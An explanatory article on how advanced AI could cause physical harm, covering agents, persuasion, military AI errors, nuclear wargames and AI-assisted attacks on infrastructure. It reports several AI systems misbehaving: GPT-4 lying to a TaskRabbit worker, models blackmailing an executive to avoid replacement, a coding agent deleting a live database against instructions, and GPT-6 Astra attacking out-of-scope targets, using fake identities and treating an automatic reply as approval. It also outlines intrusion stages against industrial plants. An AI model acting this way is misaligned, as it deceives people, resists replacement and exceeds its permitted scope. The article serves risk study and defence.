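# Physical risks from advanced AI and how states and civilians would defend against them

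## How a computer program could cause physical harm

Physical risks from advanced AI are the ways AI systems could injure or kill people, even though they are computer programs without bodies. These risks include cyberattacks on machinery, biological and chemical weapons, armed drones, and AI systems that escape human control. The possible harm ranges from a single road death to human extinction, and experts disagree sharply about how likely the worst scenarios are.

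An AI program outputs only signals, such as text, computer code or commands, so it can cause physical harm only through machines or people that act on them. Many people conclude that the danger must be small. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay written to rebut this view, presents a sceptic who argues that an AI without robot bodies has very few ways to affect the world and would hardly turn against the people who maintain its servers and power supply. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, treats the lack of a body as the best counterargument to his own claim that a large population of very capable AI systems could take over the world. He answers that such systems could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of someone they have never met. *How will AIs be able to affect us if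 they're digital?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

Both sides agree that an AI system can injure people only through a person who acts on a message, a machine that carries out a command, or a substance that someone has made. They disagree about how easily an AI system could cause harm in these ways, and about who or what would stop it.

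### Models, agents and machines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a letter, write a program and interpret a photograph. By itself, a model only turns inputs into outputs.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build agents by giving a model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The model then works in a loop, in which it makes a plan, calls a tool, receives the result as new input and produces the next step. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can buy a train ticket.

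A cyber-physical system is a machine or installation that software moves or regulates, such as a pump, a car, a drone or a power station. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in the glossary entry *cyber physical systems* as a system that integrates computation with physical processes. NIST's topic page *cyber-physical systems CPS* lists traffic management, manufacturing, health care and energy supply as areas of use. These systems matter here because they turn data in a message into heat, pressure or movement, whether or not they contain AI.

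### From signal to injury

To injure someone, a program needs a goal or instruction, access to something outside itself, a physical means of harm, and a victim within reach.

A hypothetical care home uses an AI agent to run its heating and hot water. Residents have complained about cold showers, so the manager tells the agent to end the complaints. The agent uses its login to the boiler's controller to set the water far above the usual temperature. A resident with little feeling in her hands turns on a tap and scalds herself.

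People could have interrupted this chain of events at any step. The manager could have included a maximum temperature in the instruction, or the developer could have trained the model to ask before changing a safety setting. The home could have given the agent a login that let it read the temperature but not change it. A thermostatic mixing valve, a mechanical part that blends in cold water before the tap, would have kept the water below scalding temperature whatever the controller did. If everything else had failed, a carer could still have protected the resident by checking the water with a thermometer. Unlike better instructions or training, the valve works even if nobody knows what the agent did or why, and nobody can reset it over the network.

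Much of the published advice concentrates on access. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, notes that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only when it has tools to act. The risk is greater when the tools can act rather than only read, when the environment is less constrained, and when the stakes are higher. Bengio and colleagues break an agent's surroundings down into criticality, access and permissions. In the care home, the hot water is critical because frail people depend on it, the agent has access through the network line to the boiler, and it has permission to change the setting without asking anyone.

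*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, a rule long known in computer security as least privilege. The paper, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, concentrates on these external limits because researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies inside a model would lead to disaster. That is a sensible priority, but the limits also make agents less useful. An agent that cannot change a boiler's settings cannot fix cold showers, so every business that buys an agent will be tempted to grant it more permissions.

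### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails or misreads its surroundings. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with AI. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Writers often call such a system a rogue AI, though the term need not imply motive or malice.

Accidents, misuse and loss of control could all make the tap water dangerously hot. In an accident, a broken sensor might report that the water is cold, causing the agent to heat it further. In a case of misuse, a dismissed contractor whose password still works might tell the agent to raise the temperature. In a loss of control, the manager might see the high setting and lower it, only for the agent, still following the instruction to end complaints, to raise it again and switch off the alert that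 warned her.

The controller receives the same command each time and the water gets just as hot, so the route the harm takes is separate from what set it off. The mixing valve protects the resident in every version, whereas cancelling the contractor's password does nothing about a broken sensor. The shared route also complicates attribution, or working out who or what carried out an attack. The controller's log might record only that the agent's login raised the temperature, and investigators would have to reconstruct the rest from the agent's own records, if anyone had kept them.

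The risk from misuse depends largely on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available help, such as internet search. The contractor gains almost nothing, since he could probably have changed the setting himself. Someone who lacked the knowledge to do harm alone might gain a lot. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models often comply more readily as agents with tools than as chatbots, and incidents with agents are increasing.

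Authors define "loss of control" differently. Bengio and colleagues use it only for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers far milder events, because it refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real case, in which a coding system deleted a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This fits the European wording, but not a definition that requires there to be no clear path to regaining control. The wider sense is more useful for tracing injuries, because a loss of control that engineers end within an hour can still kill someone.

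Negligent harm is hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant placed it between the two. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 is similarly hard to classify. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

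Nobody at Uber meant to hurt anyone, but people had deliberately removed a working safeguard. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that when people talk about accidents and misuse, they focus on the last step before the harm, although the causes usually start much earlier, in competition between firms or between states. Their point also applies to loss of control, because whoever decides what an agent is allowed to access has a budget and a deadline.

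### Four scales of harm

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ enormously, so it helps to keep four scales apart.

- Individual deaths: one person or a few people die in one place. A single faulty command to a single machine can be enough.
- Mass casualties: one event kills or injures more people than local hospitals and rescue services can treat. The harm has to reach many people at once, through a service they share, a substance that spreads, or a large number of machines.
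- Defeat of a state: a government loses the power to run its territory or protect its population. The attack must continue, or its effects must last, while police, armed forces and engineers respond.
- Extinction: everyone dies, including people in shelters and on remote islands.

Evidence that AI can cause harm at one scale is weak evidence that it can cause harm at a larger one. The fact that a car can kill a pedestrian does not show that cars could bring down a government. The sceptic's remark about servers is also a stronger objection to the largest harms than to the smallest. An agent can scald a resident while human staff keep its data centre running, but AI systems could outlast humanity only if they were self-sufficient, meaning able to keep their power, chips and machines running without human workers.

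In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. People could survive enslavement or containment, so the fall of every government and the death of every person need separate arguments.

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They use economic damage as a stand-in for both. Events below about $1.4 billion count as "deviation", a threshold they adapted from the one the US government uses for a national-level cyberattack on data. Above that is "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain with great difficulty, and then "strict" loss of control, which means extinction. Economic damage is a crude measure, since one death would fall in the same class as a nuisance. In a survey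 of 130 works, they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail to estimate the damage. Four of those 12 ended in extinction, although they caution that this share may be inflated because the economic damage from extinction is unusually easy to estimate.

### Skill with software and skill with matter

Current AI agents do well at some kinds of work and poorly at others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then records how long a task can take people before models start to fail at it. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains that are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's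 GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Such figures do not mean that an agent reliably finishes a week's work, because METR's charts generally give the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam explains this measure and argues that performance on real work lags far behind. OpenAI's internal figures partly support him. Without human help, the company's agents complete 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Both rates had at least doubled since March 2026. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its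 staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

None of this measures skill with physical things. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that general-purpose AI could not yet use robots to do useful physical work such as housework. Training is probably part of the reason. Developers have made their largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer automatically, and Newsroom America notes that the same method is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Physical work is often slow to confirm because, for example, a chemical reaction needs time to finish. Amodei imagines AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit them.

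This weakness matters a great deal for some routes and hardly at all for others. An AI system would need physical skill to steer a robot through a crowded ward. In the care home it needed none, because engineers had already built a machine that heats water to whatever temperature is entered. A person who follows an AI system's instructions can likewise do the physical work for it. An agent's access to equipment and people may therefore be a better guide to the danger than its intelligence.

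Assessing the overall danger requires answering three questions. First, in which routes from a computer signal to a physical injury could every step work with existing people, machines and materials? Second, which defences would work, from restricted logins to armed force and civil defence (measures that protect the population and keep essential services running during an attack or disaster)? Third, how do the scenarios compare with the harm already on record?

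## Harm done through people: hired helpers, deceived staff and military commanders

A person can do the physical work that an AI agent cannot. The mixing valve in the care home was safe from the agent because nobody could reset it over the network, but a plumber could remove it in minutes, and the agent would only have to arrange the visit. It could pay the plumber, lie about the reason for the job, persuade him or threaten him, or it could find someone who wanted the residents harmed.

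An AI system could also mislead people who already control weapons. A military officer who trusts a false AI summary can launch aircraft even if nobody meant to deceive him.

### Paying and deceiving helpers

To hire someone for a job, an AI agent needs money, an account in some name and a way to check that the work was done. A business that gives its agent a payment card and an email address has supplied most of this. If a care home lets its agent order repairs, a plumber has no reason to find the agent's booking odd.

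An agent acting without its owner's permission has more trouble hiring a worker. Banks and payment companies check customers' identities and block transfers that look unusual, and the card's owner may notice the charge. The worker may also refuse, or ask why anyone would remove a valve that prevents scalds.

Researchers tried a harmless version of this in 2023 while testing GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker accepted this explanation and solved the puzzle. Few people would accept so thin an explanation for something dangerous, however, and we don't yet know how often workers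 would take on a physical job for an AI agent without asking questions.

Deceiving someone about a task's purpose works best when the task is ordinary. A work order promising a new valve tomorrow would make removing the old one look like maintenance. The agent needs a believable identity and enough knowledge of the organisation to imitate its habits. At least one agent has used fake identities during testing. The agent could split the job so that one contractor takes out the valve, another raises the boiler temperature, and neither sees the danger. But splitting the work creates more messages and invoices, and involves more people who might compare notes. A plumber can end the scheme by ringing the manager on a number he already has, and so can a rule that two members of staff must approve any change to safety equipment.

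People already use false authority in this way. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that Chinese operators allegedly posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident living in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI learned of the operation because a Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT like a diary to record the work. An AI system that recruited or deceived people from a company's servers would usually leave similar records there, but the company would have no such records for a model run on private computers.

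### Persuasion

A helper who knows what the job involves needs a reason to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI models and skilled people persuade others. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and two other universities ran its four experiments, which included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

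In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

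The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. One group had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
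|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

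The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims closely predicted how much opinions changed, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive. Participants could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. This helps anyone who wants to deceive a helper, but the AI's advantage may shrink in a phone call or a face-to-face meeting, which the researchers did not test.

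The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate.

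Recruiting someone to violence is much harder than persuading them to give a few pence to a children's charity, which is legal, immediate and approved of by most people. A person who agrees to hurt others risks prison or death and has to overcome a moral objection. Preparation may take weeks, during which the effect of a conversation can wear off and friends or relatives can intervene. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may be more persuasive than strangers but not more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts. Some attackers have consulted chatbots, but a person who has already chosen violence and wants help with it is misusing the chatbot, not being recruited by it.

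A recruiter needs only one person among many thousands, and the average response of paid survey participants is a poor guide to how the most susceptible person would respond. An AI system could also talk to the same person every day for months, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. However, searching for a susceptible person risks exposure, because everyone who rejects the approach has a written record to show the police. Identity checks on messaging platforms also limit how many strangers the system can reach.

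### Blackmail and willing allies

To blackmail someone, an AI system needs a damaging secret, proof that it holds the secret, and a channel that the victim cannot trace. An agent with access to a company's email might come across the first two while working. In *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers learned from a fictional company's email that an executive was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair to stop him from replacing them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to keep running, and no real person received a threat.

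A blackmail victim can go to the police, with the demand as evidence, or confess the secret so that the threat no longer works. The more dangerous the demand, the stronger the victim's reason to report it, since few people would help kill strangers to hide an affair. Blackmail is therefore more likely to make someone hand over a password or unlock a door than take part in an attack.

Willing allies need neither payment nor threats. They may share the AI system's apparent goal, expect a reward or feel attached to the system. They can bring their own money, identity and equipment, which removes most of the obstacles to hiring a stranger. The system only has to find them and keep the contact secret. Informants and undercover officers are the obvious defence. Allies can also give themselves away by boasting or making mistakes, or change their minds. Investigators may struggle to work out whether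 an ally was directing the AI system or following it, which complicates attribution.

The comparison with crime bosses who gave orders from prison is incomplete, because their power depended partly on gang members knowing them and expecting other members to punish disobedience. An AI system that writes to strangers starts with neither advantage.

Large plans are also harder to hide than small ones. If each helper independently had a 5% chance of alerting the police, a plan with one helper would stay secret 95% of the time. With 20 helpers the chance would fall to about 36% (0.95^20), and with 100 it would be below 1%. In practice the risks are not independent, because one arrest can lead to others. They also vary between helpers, because a plumber who thinks he is doing routine maintenance has nothing to report. Human accomplices are therefore most plausible in plans that need a few ordinary-looking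 jobs rather than a large number of people.

### How a wrong identification becomes a military operation

A military commander already has the people, weapons and authority that a hidden AI system would struggle to assemble, so a commander who acts on a single false belief can cause great harm.

On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described such a case for CNN. It took place that spring, during the US war with Iran. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays the CNN report at length, the events ran as follows:

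1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The system combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
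4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

The official format probably mattered as much as the original error. People tend to have at least some doubt about a chatbot's answer, but the analyst had put this one into the kind of document officers normally rely on, and nothing in its appearance showed that a machine had guessed at the cargo. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking. Time pressure makes it worse, because a ship may move out of reach while someone checks the original manifest. Intelligence veterans told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that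 younger analysts might trust the tools too readily.

The story is credible but unconfirmed. It rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, and the many outlets that repeated it add no independent evidence. They also disagree on how many sources described the preparations to board the ship. Ynetnews attributes the account of the boarding party and the aircraft to all four, while Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the preparations to board to two. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

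The US military has neither confirmed nor denied the story. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. A Pentagon official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department rigorously verifies its intelligence. The claim that the false report "almost started a war" comes from a single source. War would have followed only if China had responded to the boarding with force and neither government had backed down.

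If the account is accurate, this was an accident. Nobody has suggested that the chatbot was pursuing a goal of its own, and a person caught the error. But officials also told CNN that the US military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it. The same gap could let through false intelligence that an AI system produced in pursuit of some goal.

Target selection carries a similar danger. The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets in Iran and missed a note saying that one of them was a school, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reported by The Decoder. Central Command reviewed targets before the operations, but it is unclear whether anyone began an optional further vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of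 a campaign. The warning was already in the files, so a more accurate model might not have been necessary if someone had read the note and had time to act on it.

Armed forces are nevertheless adopting these tools quickly. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make AI available to about 3 million military and civilian staff. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a US government statement of 1 May announcing that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to provide frontier AI on classified networks, partly to support decisions in combat. According to The Decoder, a later Pentagon plan treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than AI whose goals imperfectly match its users' intentions.

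China has similar ambitions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for suppliers that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that it was seeking AI for command, intelligence and targeting. These requests are good evidence of what the military wants, but not of what it has working. Each side can cite the other's progress as a reason to spend less time on checks.

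Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the US military is not using AI to replace humans. Even if that is true, keeping humans involved may offer limited protection, since people made every decision in the reported operation against the Chinese ship. An officer who sees only the finished report can do little more than approve it. To correct a machine's mistake, an officer needs access to the original evidence, enough time to examine it and the authority to stop the operation.

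### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The stakes are highest in decisions about nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for a battlefield rather than for destroying cities. News reports widely quoted this figure, which is a share of games, not of the models' turns. All-out nuclear war was rare, and the figure does not show whether even a full nuclear war could kill everyone.

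The instructions help explain the result. One scenario stated that the model's opponent was trying to overthrow its government and that defeat would mean prison or execution for its leaders. It described the taboo on nuclear weapons as justified, but added that when a nation faces annihilation "all options must be considered". It also set a limit of 20 turns. A model that uses a nuclear weapon in this scenario may simply be continuing the dramatic story in the prompt, and nobody dies if it does. A real leader also hears from advisers, allies and officers, some of whom can delay or refuse an order.

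War games with human players have some of the same weaknesses. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, which researchers use to study whether cyberattacks on nuclear command systems make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear and cyber experts play the members of a national security cabinet for three hours. The researchers change particular facts about the crisis for different teams and compare the teams' decisions. To keep other differences from affecting the comparison, they use fictional countries and a fixed plot, so a team's decision in the first round does not change the second round.

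A game like this can show whether a particular fact makes players more cautious, but it cannot measure how often real leaders would launch, and neither can the 95% figure. Researchers would have to give human teams the same crises and instructions to find out whether the models are more aggressive than people. They would also learn more from changing one feature of the prompt at a time, such as the deadline, than from the overall total.

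The study is more relevant to AI's role as an adviser. A model's tendencies can matter even if no government gives it launch codes. If officers ask a model to list their options in a crisis, and it regularly presents a limited nuclear strike as reasonable, it could influence the decision before the leader is involved.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements that came without inspections, and inspectors would find it very difficult to check how much a secret command system relies on AI.

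The United States and China may be able to agree on more. Evan Medeiros, a former official on the US National Security Council, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that China had refused to engage on nuclear arms control and missile defence but seemed more interested in talking about AI. After President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, according to Axios.

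The American commitment of 2022 is the more useful of the two because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. A president could keep sole control of the launch order and still act on a false warning written by an AI system. To prevent that, officers would have to trace the warning back to the original radar or satellite data, and they may have only minutes to do so if a missile is in flight.

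## Attacks on power, water, hospitals and other essential services

An attacker can work through a computer network without hiring or misleading people, because power companies, waterworks and hospitals already use software to run their machines. Such an attack could injure people by making a machine operate dangerously or by stopping a service they need to stay alive. Stopping a service is usually easier, since an intruder can switch off a pump without knowing how to break it.

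### From a stolen password to a damaged machine

Most utilities have an office network for email and billing and an industrial control network that runs the machinery. An intruder who wants to cause physical damage generally has to get through five stages:

1. Entry: the intruder gets into one computer, for example with a guessed password or through a flaw in its software.
2. Movement: the intruder finds a way from there to the industrial control network.
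3. Understanding: the intruder works out what each controller does and which changes would be dangerous.
4. Change: the intruder sends commands that alter the physical process.
5. Defeating protection: the intruder keeps safety equipment and staff from stopping the process before it does damage.

Attackers can enter and move through company networks in similar ways everywhere, because companies use much the same office software. The later stages of an attack differ from plant to plant. Two waterworks may own the same model of controller, but a command that fills a tank in one may drain a filter in the other. The effect also depends on pipe sizes, pressures and old repairs that only the local engineers may remember. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) sorts recent attacks by whether the intruder understood the machinery well enough to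 break it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky described many of the attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

An intruder with little skill can still cause disruption. At one food plant, an attacker changed the central controller's login details and locked the operators out. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen and made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes, according to *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a blog post by Hammer that draws on US government documents.

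Separate safety systems limit what an intruder can do with the main controls. Many plants have a second controller that shuts the process down if pressure or temperature passes a limit, and mechanical devices such as relief valves, which work whatever the software does. Intruders can also attack the safety controller, as they did in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but their malware triggered a shutdown, which led staff to discover it.

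Staff can also run many machines by hand. When hackers took over a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, the operators disconnected it and ran the station manually. According to Hammer, hackers have never caused a blackout on the US grid, seized control of a US gas pipeline or contaminated US tap water. But manual operation needs enough trained people, and he notes that remote connections let two people run a plant that once needed six.

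AI could help intruders find and understand industrial equipment. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* summarises an investigation by Dragos, an industrial security company, into an intrusion at a water utility. The intruder asked Anthropic's Claude to map the utility's internal network. Claude identified a server for monitoring and controlling machinery and recommended it as a priority target, although the intruder had not asked it to look for industrial systems.

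Evidence on the later stages is thinner. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which Frenos, another security company, gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot explain the gap. The models also did not carry out their plans, and they started with information that a real intruder would have to find.

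Skilled attackers may gain the most. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that advanced attackers could use machine learning to model an industrial process and so fail less often, but that this was unlikely to help less sophisticated attackers. Hostile states also have the most time to collect the data needed for such models. According to Hammer, US agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

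### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out a whole attack on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network. In the range called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a small company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates a better-protected research company, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find.

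The results below come from three AISI publications: *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
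|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (December) | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (December) | 11 of 11 |
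| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 12 of 12 |

The total for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

Cooling Tower is the range most relevant to physical damage. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt barely tested its skill with industrial controls. About a month later, a newer version completed the range three times. Cooling Tower is still a seven-step simulation, much simpler than a working plant, where a wrong command can set off an alarm or stop a machine.

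Results from the Zero Energy cyber range show how cheap a difficult intrusion could become. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model was given only the objective, administrator control of the research department's Windows computers, and devised its own techniques. This corresponds to entry and movement in the five stages of a physical attack, but the range had no pump or power line for the model to disrupt.

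None of the three ranges had a security team watching for intruders. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, actions that would have triggered an alert carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. AISI had turned off the models' own safeguards against misuse and, for technical reasons, one of Windows' security features. A misconfigured router also gave the models access to internal services that they should have had to break into.

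Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

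Models have also improved at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, according to tests by the security company Irregular. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on "hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

An intruder who cannot break into a utility directly may be able to get in through its suppliers. In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other organisations install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra did this without being asked during simulated security tests. The model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra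 also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so the figure does not describe the public version of the model. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. But even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. It often asked permission first, and sometimes treated an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test in July, so using a simulation does not guarantee that such behaviour stays harmless.

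An attack on a utility could begin with no human attacker. An AI agent working on an unrelated task could compromise a program that a waterworks happens to use. The agent would be unlikely to cause a particular physical effect by chance, but industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected network traffic. Sabin notes that even a failed attack could disrupt essential operations.

### How losing a service kills people

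Whether a power outage kills people depends largely on how long it lasts and what they need in the meantime. On 23 December 2015, hackers remotely disconnected substations belonging to three Ukrainian power companies, cutting off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers travelled to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours, and officials reported no deaths.

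In February 2021 a winter storm, rather than an attacker, caused a much longer blackout in Texas. The storm froze power and gas equipment, and more than four million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for days. The Texas Department of State Health Services counted 246 deaths linked to the storm, about two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. Some people died of carbon monoxide poisoning, a common danger when households run generators or burn fuel indoors. The count also includes road accidents, so lost power did not cause every death.

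Hospitals can lose patients much sooner, even if they still have power. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, to attack Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. The attackers did not need to touch any bedside equipment to make hospitals postpone thousands of appointments and operations. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed a year later that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

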